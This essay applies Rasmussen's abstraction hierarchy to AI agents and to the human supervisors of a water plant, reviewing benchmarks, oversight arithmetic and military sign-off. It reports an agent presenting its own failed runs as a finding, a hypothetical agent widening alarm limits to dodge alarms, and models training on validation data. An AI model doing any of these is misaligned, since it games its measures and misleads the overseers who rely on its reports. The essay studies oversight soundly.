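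Rasmussen and Lind noticed a further difficulty. The right level for a diagnosis depends on the goal, but the goal depends on what the diagnosis finds. If the operator just wants to keep the users supplied, the balance is enough, because letting in another half a kilogram per second and turning up the heater to match makes up the loss. If the operator wants to stop the loss, someone has to walk round the reservoir and find the hose. They concluded that the search needs a strategy for moving through the levels and setting priorities. In a program like the one described here, the programmer has already chosen that strategy.

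### Language models that write the levels

An engineer has to draw a flow model by hand, which takes time and skill. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tried something close to automating that work. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a formal description of the actions available in a situation and a purpose in plain English. The model had to write a simpler description that left out whatever didn't matter for the purpose. Human experts and checking software then checked its output for mistakes.

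GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternatives, turning "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into "book accommodation", or sequences, turning entering a user name and then a password into "log in". It was also better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the facts that the actions change. Of these examples, only merging alternatives moves up a means-ends link, because the hotel and the Airbnb are both means of getting accommodation. Logging in is a whole made of parts, and part-whole relations are a separate dimension in the hierarchy.

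Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, tested the opposite direction, from an abstract instruction to concrete actions. Models had to follow instructions to paint a picture on a board of hexagonal tiles. "A blue flower" stands for seven tiles in a certain arrangement. Earlier work had found that models do worse as instructions become more abstract. Lisha and Tsarfaty gave models from late 2025 a library of 41 human-written functions for shapes, positions and transformations. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct tiles and penalises wrong ones, Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting scored 0.745 without the library and 0.853 with it, slightly above the human score of 0.82. The library made no difference to the simplest instructions and helped most with the abstract ones. When the models had to write the library themselves, they recovered only part of the gain,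 and the results varied between attempts.

These models were evidently better at using a layer of concepts than at inventing one. Lind's approach divides the work in much the same way, with an engineer drawing the model and a program reasoning with it. But a flower made of tiles is again an example of parts and wholes, and newer models are now available.

The two experiments and the tests of AI agents that follow did not use Rasmussen's levels, so placing their results on the hierarchy requires inference. A direct test would give a model the drawings of an unfamiliar plant and ask it to fill in all five levels. The tester would then introduce a fault, change one of the purposes, and check whether the model revised only the parts of its description that the change affected.

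### Choosing the means to a given end

Rasmussen's levels can describe a research project as well as a plant. The functional purpose of a machine-learning project might be to produce a program that answers customers' questions reliably. Its abstract function consists of the measures of progress, the computing time available and the trade-off between them. Gathering data, training and testing are generalized functions. The levels below these describe the particular programs and processors and their locations.

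*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose experiments in such projects. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. The eight tasks covered topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run could use one H100, a processor common in AI research, for up to 40 hours.

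Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half the computing time of the best expert. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks, and the 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

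The task reaches the level of abstract function, because the model has to decide how to make the most progress with limited computing. Every task gave the models their goal, which was to get the highest possible score on a hidden set of test data, and they could check their progress on a similar set. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems worth solving as part of a researcher's taste, but they did not measure this ability.

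The models came closer to reasoning about purposes in a variation on four of the tasks, where they knew that a score existed but not how it worked. They had to decide what to measure, and in almost every run they built their own test. Claude Opus 5.0 often chose public data that matched its guess about the hidden set, whereas the older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their own scores. Still, choosing a measure for a stated purpose is a decision about abstract function, and here the models made that decision themselves.

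The models rarely changed the kind of solution they were looking for. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the result reflects the tasks, or the 40 hours of computing, more than a difference between people and machines.

### Work that somebody hands over

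Research staff at AI companies now give agents much of their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task, with agents completing 79 percent of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the company's view that humans are still central to AI development.

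The researchers set the goals here by handing over the tasks. The two kinds of task seem to belong to different levels of the hierarchy. Monitoring a training run mostly means comparing its measures of progress with what they should be, which is work at the level of abstract function. Serving code has to fit particular machines and programs, so it belongs mainly to physical function. If this reading is right, the agents did much better at the higher level than at the lower one, and machines will not necessarily master the levels in order from the bottom up.

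In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a wider range of work by giving them 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The best agent matched or beat the professional's result on 2.5 percent of the projects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 1.7 percent. These first scores date from October 2025, before the release of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what current agents can do.

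A freelance project can involve every level, from the format of a file to what the client wants the work for. The client decides that purpose and writes the brief. To do well, a freelancer often has to guess what the client left out, so a high score probably requires some interpretation of the purpose. But each project gets a single verdict, so the index can't show at which level an agent went wrong.

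### When nobody has defined success

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a member of staff had submitted it. It had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

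In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Like the crack in the reservoir wall, the failed runs were a fault only because of the purpose, which was to measure the models' abilities. If the purpose had been to find out how the models cope with a tight limit, the same 22 percent would have been a result. Epoch had given GPT-6 Astra the actual purpose, but the model still had to apply it to something nobody had mentioned in advance, and it lost track of what the experiment was for.

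In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports similar results from a newer round of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, reused existing ideas and tended to stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to rely on a model to notice when it has missed the point.

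Picking out a key finding requires reasoning at the level of functional purpose, because what counts as key depends on what the readers want to know. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a related weakness in models that were otherwise good at choosing experiments. The best human experts began by repeating a run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated runs, so it had less basis for telling a real improvement from luck.

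Anthropic has tested a judgement that comes nearer to choosing a goal. Its benchmark TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal, asks a model to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers supplied the standard answers, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and chance would give 50. The model was choosing between project goals, but both goals in each pair served the same purpose of making AI safer. The score measures only agreement with researchers, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which one worked better.

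In these results, how clearly a task is defined seems to matter more than its level in the hierarchy. Models did well when somebody had defined success, such as a score to raise or a training run to keep on course, and worse when they had to work out what would count as success. Hong and colleagues likewise found that the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that calls for judgement. This pattern is closer to Cummings's ordering of tasks by uncertainty than to a boundary between two of Rasmussen's levels.

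None of the tests let an agent choose its own functional purpose, because researchers need a common standard to compare agents, and that standard has to come from a purpose fixed beforehand. If one agent decided to cure a disease and another to write a symphony, no score could rank them. So we learn little from the results about how well agents would revise a purpose if they were allowed to. A language model will readily propose a revision. If asked whether the first reservoir really needs to be at 40 °C, for example, it will give reasons for choosing 38 °C. The quality of those reasons depends on the model's competence, but it doesn't determine who is entitled to act on them.

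### The plant's purpose and the agent's

The purposes discussed so far have been those of the plant or the project. But an agent that chooses its own actions also behaves as if it had goals, and those goals may differ from the purposes of the plant or project.

In 1983 Rasmussen applied his five levels to people. He remarked that at work, people predict one another's behavior from the top down. They rely on what they believe about a colleague's intentions and motives, on common sense about what people can do, and on knowledge of how things are usually done. Bottom-up causal explanations play "literally no role". A shift manager, for example, expects the night operator to phone before shutting down a reservoir because operators at this plant always do, and because nobody wants to be blamed for leaving a hospital without water. The manager doesn't need to consider the operator's physiology.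 Rasmussen thought the values and myths of a workplace were the most important thing to know for predicting what people there will do in an unfamiliar situation.

Rasmussen expected people to rely increasingly on intentions to predict machines as well, because information and control systems were becoming more complex. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued in 1971 that the practical way to predict a good chess computer is to work out which move would best serve its aims. Such a prediction can succeed whether or not the computer really wants anything.

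The table sets Rasmussen's levels for a person beside those of the water plant. The column for an AI agent extends the scheme by analogy.

| Level | Water plant | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supplying water at 40 °C and 20 °C without damage | Values, myths, religion, intentions | The goals and limits that its choices of action serve |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy; priorities among users | Information processing | Flow of information; priorities among its goals |
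| Generalized function | Heating, storing, supplying | Psychological mechanisms of thought and feeling | Planning, searching, remembering, using tools |
| Physical function | What the pumps, valves and heaters do | Physiology | Calculations in the model; working of particular tools |
| Physical form | Location and condition of the equipment | Anatomy | Stored files and the chips that run them |

Imagine that the owner of the water plant puts an agent in charge and judges it by the number of temperature alarms. On most days, the agent avoids alarms by delivering water at the right temperature, so nobody can tell whether its purpose is to heat the water properly or to avoid alarms. When the second heater starts to fail, an agent whose purpose is to heat the water properly will call a technician, while one whose purpose is to avoid alarms may widen the alarm limits if it has access to them.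 The plant's functional purpose is the same in both cases, and only the purpose at the top of the agent's own hierarchy differs.

Human operators also have purposes of their own, such as earning a wage, having a peaceful night and keeping the good opinion of their colleagues. Managers know these purposes from long experience and share many of them. They have much less of this background knowledge about an AI agent, and Rasmussen thought such knowledge was very important for prediction.

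TasteVal offers a small example of the gap. Models could check their progress on a validation set, and the score was meant to show how well a method would do on new data. The most common rule violation, accounting for 33 percent of invalid submissions, was training on that set, which can raise the score without improving the method. Jaffe and Sherburn checked the official submissions of the four current leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and found no violations. They attribute the low rates partly to their careful design of the prompts and tasks, so the agents might behave differently in a less carefully designed workplace.

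Amelink found a way to describe systems that contain controllers with their own targets, which Lind had considered a deep problem for the hierarchy. Amelink drew a separate abstraction hierarchy for each control problem and nested them. For a set of small drones, the problems ranged from keeping one aircraft in the air, through navigation, to a joint mission for several aircraft. Each solution could then be used in solving the next problem up. The method also worked for racing yachts, which have little automation. In that analysis, the crew's skill at handling the boat was a basis for speed, tactics and strategy.

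This nesting works well for drones because their designers derived each controller's target from the problem above it. An AI agent's goals come from its training as well as its instructions, and neither guarantees that those goals match the plant's. An analyst who adds the agent to the diagram therefore can't copy its purpose from the level above and has to infer it from the agent's behaviour, for instance by setting up situations where avoiding alarms and delivering good water require different actions.

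## The argument that supervisors are left no level of their own

Suppose that an agent has passed tests of this kind at the water plant. It delivers good water even when it could simply silence the alarms, and after a pump failure it ranks the users as sensibly as the operator would. The operator was there to look after purposes and priorities, and now seems to have nothing left to look after. The argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

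1. People have a distinctive level only where they do something better than the machine.
2. AI now reasons at the upper levels as well as supervisors do.
3. No level lies above functional purpose.
4. Therefore, supervisors have no distinctive level left.

The premises do not cover the three lower levels. The conclusion depends on the assumption that machines already do better than people at those levels, so anyone who thinks people are still better at some of that work can accept all three premises and reject the conclusion.

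Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, come close to the same conclusion without mentioning levels. They write that a strong language model's mistakes are much harder to detect than a weak one's, which are crude enough for anyone to spot. They argue that supervising an AI "exceeds human capabilities" when it handles more data than a person can and uses a model the person doesn't understand. They still want people to have a role, and they want designers to find one that people can fill before anyone designs the screens.

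### Two agents at one level

The levels describe the plant and don't divide the work between operator and machine, so both can think about what a reservoir is for. Rasmussen and Lind suggested something like this for complex emergencies, with the operator and the computer working on the same problem in parallel.

Zinsli and colleagues give an invented example from a company that designs heating and ventilation systems. An engineer proposes several systems for a building, and the AI lists the evidence for and against each. The engineer then chooses a system and checks the calculations. The engineer and the AI are working on the same trade-offs. The engineer doesn't have to be better than the AI at weighing them, as long as the two together choose better than the AI would alone.

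The premise that people must be better somewhere is plausible only if "distinctive" means "exclusive". The argument then shows only that supervisors have no level to themselves, which is also true of two doctors who treat the same patient. If "distinctive" means "useful", the premise is false, because a second judge who is worse overall can still catch some of the first one's mistakes. The premise also leaves out authority, since a person may be entitled to decide something that a machine would decide better.

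In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) advised AI researchers to build skills that complement what AI can do. He expects AI to amplify people's abilities more than it replaces them. But human judgment doesn't automatically complement an AI's. For example, an operator who keeps correcting a good controller can make the plant run worse.

### When a weaker judge still helps

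Suppose the machine makes the wrong decision in a share p of cases. The supervisor catches and corrects a share c of these errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the sound decisions. If both kinds of error cost the same, supervision helps only if

cp > f(1 − p)

The left side is the share of all cases that the supervisor corrects, and the right side is the share that the supervisor spoils.

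If the agent at the water plant gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, it makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. An operator who catches 30 percent of the errors corrects 6. To correct more decisions than they spoil, the operator must spoil fewer than 6 of the 980 sound ones, so f must be below about 0.6 percent (0.3 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98).

An operator who overrides the agent at every disagreement will not stay below that limit. Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, and the operator, judging every case independently, gets 90 percent right. The operator would correct 18 of the agent's errors but reverse 98 of its correct decisions, so the agent is right in about 84 percent of disagreements. A good operator working with a better agent should therefore usually let it go ahead, and step in only with a particular reason to think it is wrong.

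The two errors seldom do equal harm. If a wrong decision by the agent does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the limit on f rises to about 6 percent. The limit falls if the wrong override does more harm, as when an operator cuts off a hospital's water on a false suspicion. A supervisor who can pause a decision and check it risks only a delay, which may do little harm in a plant that responds slowly.

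*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar on human oversight, lists three requirements: the errors have to be detectable, the overseer has to be able to identify them, and the available interventions have to work. A shortfall in any of these reduces the catch rate, c. For example, if 60 percent of the agent's errors show up on the displays, and the operator notices 70 percent of those and can correct 70 percent of the ones noticed, c is about 29 percent. Oversight also has to limit the risks people introduce by intervening, which amounts to keeping f low.

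A more accurate agent makes the supervisor's job harder. If the agent's error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent and the operator still catches 30 percent of the errors, f has to stay below 0.06 percent for supervision to help. If Zinsli and colleagues are right that the remaining errors are harder to spot, c will fall too. At a catch rate of 10 percent, the operator would have to spoil fewer than about one sound decision in 5,000. Supervision of this kind can therefore become useless well before the agent is perfect.

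It can also fail because the person and the machine are prone to the same errors. Suppose that faulty readings cause 15 of the agent's 20 errors and mislead the operator as well. If the operator catches 30 percent of the other five, c drops to 7.5 percent and the limit on f drops to about 0.15 percent, or one sound decision in 650.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses the related problem of a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. For a weak AI, the change in the person's expected loss is proportional to 2λ − 1. Advice therefore helps when λ is below one half, but weak advice does harm when λ is above one half, because the person counts the same evidence twice. An operator who has read the outlet thermometer should not become more confident because a program that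 reads the same thermometer gives the same result.

### How well people caught a model's errors

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could add to a model that was better than they were. They took questions from existing tests of knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. They also recruited more than 420 people online, and three to five of them answered each question. On the 952 questions used for the final comparison, the model's most common answer was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the people's most common answer. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions.

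These figures imply that people had the right answer to about 29 percent of the questions the model got wrong, which is close to the catch rate assumed for the water plant. But they had the wrong answer to about 40 percent of the questions the model got right, well above the limit on f here of about 13 percent, so deferring to them at every disagreement would have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

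Xu and colleagues therefore tried several ways of using the human answer only when the model seemed unsure. The best reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, whereas always picking the right judge would have added 8.9 points. The model reported similar confidence in its right and wrong answers, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should decide, and no guide at all on the deception questions. The study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

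In another version, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, before they gave their own. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The help therefore improved people's accuracy mainly on questions where the model's answer needed no correction.

People and the model did make somewhat different mistakes. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats. People scored 83.3 percent there and the model 81.7, a difference of one question out of 60. The participants weren't chosen for expertise and the model was small, so trained operators might do better, or a stronger model might leave them fewer errors to catch. But the experiment shows that catching three errors in ten is of little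 use without a way to know when to intervene.

### Where success is hard to check

The claim that AI reasons at the upper levels as well as supervisors do is strongest where somebody has defined success. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results are easy to verify and how it performs on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

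They point to an experiment that all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked two research teams for the central questions of papers they had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the teams rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

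The agents had most of their trouble at the upper levels. They understood the questions and chose directions close to those of the human authors, but ruled them out based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They spent less than half the money for the model and stopped with hours left, although their papers fell short of their own standard.

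AI reviewers did rather better. The agents had to send their drafts to these reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The software could therefore detect that a paper had missed its purpose. But the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the experiments. "Reasoning at the upper levels" covers both detecting a shortfall and finding another way to the goal, and an AI can be good at one and poor at the other.

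Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, although when Epoch AI tested some of them, they also had trouble picking out the key findings.

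These results compare AI with researchers who had spent months on a question. The argument requires only that AI match supervisors, and an operator at three in the morning may be much easier to match than those researchers. Rasmussen's trained operators mostly skipped weighing goals. An agent that can't write a good conference paper may still rank the users of two reservoirs as well as a tired operator with ten minutes to decide.

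A thermometer can show whether the water is at 40 °C, but no instrument can show whether the hospital or the care home should have had it. The premise that AI judges better than people is therefore hardest to support in the cases that matter most for supervisors, and the opposite claim is just as hard to support there.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Supervisors might therefore keep their jobs for years after AI has overtaken them. But this is only a reason to expect a delay, and Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake. For example, they accept that slow clinical trials may limit what AI-designed drugs can achieve, and ask how to make the trials faster. A water company could similarly ask why the agent's decisions need an operator's approval.

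### Looking above functional purpose

Functional purpose is the top of the hierarchy only within the boundary the analyst has drawn around the plant. If the analyst extended that boundary to include the hospital, supplying water at 40 °C would become one of the means of caring for patients. Someone can nearly always ask "why" once more, so there is a purpose above the plant's, although it belongs to a larger system.

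Lundberg and Johansson have a level called frames, which concerns what kind of situation this is. They put it in a similar place, "outside of the activity or system". They wrote in 2020 that autonomous systems seem to behave rationally but usually lack human understanding and creativity. If that were still true, people could claim frames as their own level.

However, a machine can reframe a situation too. If demand on the plant suddenly doubles, an agent with access to the local news may suggest that a fire is the cause before the operator thinks of it. Adding another level wouldn't help, because as long as people must outperform the machine for their role to matter, each new level raises the question of whether the machine does better there.

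People might instead keep the choice of which level to work at. For example, if a reservoir loses a little water every night, someone eventually has to stop refilling it and look for the leak. This choice concerns movement among the existing five levels and is not a sixth, so people could contribute it even if no level lay above functional purpose.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at a similar choice, since they kept repairing papers whose whole approach had failed. But a programmer could tell the plant's agent to call a technician after the third night, and a better agent might think of that unprompted. People may have an advantage here now, but like any advantage in competence, it depends on how good the machines are.

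A machine that chooses the level can also prevent people from contributing what they know. In a third version of their experiment, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This didn't improve accuracy on the deception questions, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the way the model divided them. From a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Participants could answer all of these correctly without helping to detect the deception. A supervisor needs to be able to reject the machine's version of the problem, as well as answer the questions it passes on.

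### Keeping the bottom instead

Since machines can work on purposes, perhaps people should keep the lower levels. Rasmussen and Lind's computer would ask the operator about recent repairs, such as a new outlet thermometer. These are facts about physical form, which the agent can't infer from the plant's purpose.

Facts like this also give the operator a specific reason to step in. Suppose that unrecorded events cause 4 of the agent's 20 errors. The operator knows about 3 of these events and corrects the decisions they affect, but also spoils one sound decision, so the plant ends up with two fewer errors in 1,000 decisions. The operator has caught only 15 percent of the agent's errors, but f is about 0.1 percent, well below the limit of 0.3 percent. A supervisor who catches few errors can therefore be more useful than one who catches more but interferes too often.

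Sensors and robots can gradually take over this contribution. If technicians have to scan every new part, the agent may learn of the thermometer before the operator does. A camera can show the hose that a contractor has run across the yard, and a robot can inspect the reservoir wall. But a designer usually has to anticipate what will matter before choosing a sensor for it, and a robot will look behind the tank only if a person or program sends it there. Sensors can also go wrong, and technicians forget to scan parts. People are therefore likely to keep an advantage longest in old plants with few sensors and many improvised repairs, for as long as the owner finds it cheaper to ask them than to install more equipment.

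People can contribute at any level of the hierarchy, not only the bottom, when they know something the machine doesn't. The operator may have heard from a neighbour that the hospital has moved its patients out for the weekend, which changes the priorities among the users. Or a manager may mention that the company is about to promise its customers hotter water, which changes the functional purpose.

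An operator who only reports the new thermometer and lets the agent draw the conclusions is acting as a source of information. This may prevent an accident, but it isn't supervisory control, which also requires that the operator can act on the information when the agent ignores it.

### Sign-off without interpretation

People may lose influence over decisions even to a machine that reasons worse than they do. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argues that this happens when a machine interprets the evidence and a person only approves the result. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a military target to striking it. Davidovic focuses on data fusion, in which software combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into a single picture for commanders.

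Armed forces may not yet use agents much in the way Davidovic's argument describes. Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril, combines data from thousands of sensors and can recommend actions, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. She expects armed forces to adopt such agents because they suit the task and governments have said they want them. In January 2026, for instance, the US Department of Defense announced that it would develop agents for battle management and decision support.

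In one of her examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent might find that three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck. Along the way, it can choose which sensors to trust, whether to collect more data and when to consult a person. It can also divide the commander's order into sub-goals, change their priority as the situation changes, and judge new evidence using its memory of earlier operations.

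Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. How the agent combined the data will often explain why a strike hit one truck and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer passed on the evidence against the suspect but left out an alibi supported by video. The officer's choice of evidence explains the prosecutor's mistake. Davidovic concludes that a human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" where agents fuse the data.

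She considers whether people could exercise their judgement elsewhere. Developers exercise it when they design and test the agent, but she thinks their intentions are too far removed to explain a particular strike once the agent has revised its sub-goals and drawn on its memory. People could also monitor the agent while it works, but it would process too much for them to follow without another AI tool. They would then be judging whether the agent was performing as expected rather than whether the target was the right one.

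The prosecutor example shows how much depends on who selects the evidence, but a prosecutor can also ask the police whether the suspect has an alibi. A commander's approval means more if the commander can look at the original video and refuse to go ahead until someone has checked it. A commander who sees only the agent's summary will miss whatever the agent missed, so the catch rate will be close to zero. An independent source of evidence can raise that rate. There may be no time to check one on the battlefield, since armed forces want these agents largely for their speed, and Davidovic may well be right about such cases. But the operator at the water plant can often walk over to the reservoir and look.

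Commanders depended on other people's summaries long before they had AI. Human intelligence analysts also decide what to leave out, so the commander's own judgement may never have accounted for much of the choice between two trucks. The agent mainly replaces the analyst. This still supports Davidovic's claim that human judgement disappears from an important step, but it makes the older arrangement a lower standard against which to measure the commander's role.

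Her standard also gives different results for different questions. The agent's data fusion may explain why a strike hit a particular truck, but someone's orders explain why the force was attacking trucks at all and how much danger to bystanders it accepted. Davidovic answers that the agent would process the intentions as well as the data. But human judgement could still be central to the second explanation when it is missing from the first.

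Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She recommends that governments rely less on human judgement for safety where that judgement has no real effect, and put more effort into testing and technical limits. She argues that a language model will have to interpret even a fixed rule in the software about when to consult a person. But she also recommends including parts that no language model interprets, which weakens her argument a little, because such a part could make the agent stop and ask.

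The owner of the water plant could do this by fitting the hospital's supply valve with a lock that only the operator can open. The agent then could not cut off the hospital by itself, however it interpreted its instructions, but it could still give the operator a misleading reason to unlock the valve.

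## Setting a purpose and interpreting one

The lock on the hospital's valve gives the operator the final decision about who gets the water, but it doesn't make the operator a better judge of this than the agent. A visiting engineer, a local journalist or an AI agent can each find reasons for putting the hospital first, and the agent's may be the best. But serving the hospital first is part of the plant's purpose only if someone with the authority to make that decision has made it.

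Authority of this kind doesn't depend on competence. A tennis spectator might have seen correctly that a ball was out, but the line judge's call counted. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. The system's accuracy was a good reason for the change, but its calls counted only once the club that runs the tournament adopted it. The club could also bring the line judges back.

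People could likewise keep authority over functional purpose even if machines reasoned about it better. The manager would have a reason to listen to the agent, and perhaps to let it rank the water users, but the agent would have no right to impose its own ranking. This defence of the manager's role is only as good as the reason for giving the manager, or anyone else, the right to impose one.

### What entitles someone to decide

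If a town sells its water plant to an investment fund, the fund may decide what the plant is for, within the law, even if nobody there knows how the plant works. Rasmussen mentions a marine safety official who had a similar worry after a Scandinavian ferry accident, that banks and investors were increasingly running ships in place of shipping professionals. Ownership can clearly give people authority without competence. But it protects human supervisors rather poorly, since an owner who trusts the agent can let it decide and save the supervisor's wages. Owning the plant also does not settle how much danger the owner may impose on the people who drink the water.

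Someone who has to answer for a decision also has a claim to making it. A manager who may have to explain to a court why a hospital ran dry will not want to say that the software chose. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, stress that only people can bear responsibility for the mistakes of a technical system. But a company can't create responsibility by writing a name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that blaming people who lacked the knowledge or opportunity to act differently may be unfair and difficult in court. Accountability is therefore a reason to give people real control, but it doesn't justify employing a night operator only to take the blame.

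The patients, residents and neighbours have a claim because they bear the consequences. This claim holds up best against a more competent machine. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would help, and finding a better surgeon doesn't weaken that right. But a water plant has many users who want different things, and nobody can ask them all in the ten minutes after a pump fails, so someone has to settle the priorities for them beforehand.

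### Where the plant's purpose comes from

Rasmussen's 1997 paper describes the chain of people who set and interpret a purpose. A hazardous process is at the bottom, and above it are the staff, managers, company, regulators and associations, and government. These are levels of society, separate from the five levels used to describe the plant. Legislators care about safety, but also about jobs and the balance of trade, and they write laws that rank such goals when they conflict. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace. A company then has to fit those rules to its own equipment, and its managers and staff add further details.

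For the water plant, a legislature might require that hospitals keep a supply during shortages, and a regulator might define how long an interruption may last. The company promises water at 40 °C to one group of users and 20 °C to another, and its manager lists whose supply is cut first. At least four parties have contributed to the plant's functional purpose before the operator reads the list, and each one below the legislature has interpreted what the one above decided.

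Rasmussen noted that goals are general at the top of this chain and that the number of ways to carry them out multiplies further down. Some American laws deliberately let companies choose among those ways. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and technology changed faster than that. A "general duty clause" instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and lets them work out how. People who know the workplace then make the detailed decisions, but safety becomes one of several criteria they consider every day, alongside cost and output.

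Critics worried that such laws were too loose to enforce, so governments often require companies to document how they comply and to show the documents to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk. This gives the people at risk some way to object, even though they have no part in running the plant.

The chain does not always work as a source of authority. Rasmussen mapped the relations behind several shipping accidents and found that influence also ran upwards. The shipping industry influenced legislators, and shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them. If a company helped write a law it obeys, its obedience is weaker evidence that it serves the people the law should protect.

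People can also affect a purpose they are not responsible for. Another of his maps traces an accident in which a lorry left the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The immediate causes included snow, a narrow road and the design of the tank, and the underlying ones included the haulage company's schedule, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy. Each decision-maker had their own goals. The transport scheduler was trying to deliver goods on time, and the regional planner was planning roads. Providing clean water was the purpose of a different organisation, which had no say in either decision.

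### How safe is "safely"?

The strength of people's authority over the top level depends on how much that level leaves open. Suppose the company tells its agent to "produce safely", and the agent finds two plans for the coming year. Plan A yields 100 units of water with a risk of 4. Plan B yields 90 units with a risk of 1. The agent can compare them with a simple formula:

score = yield − λ × risk

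Here λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the amount of water the company would give up to avoid one unit of risk. Plan A scores 100 − 4λ and plan B scores 90 − λ, so A wins if

100 − 4λ > 90 − λ, or λ < 10/3.

If λ is 2, plan A wins 92 to 88, but if λ is 5, plan B wins 85 to 80. "Produce safely" doesn't determine which value to use, and a sincere manager could defend either plan as safe production.

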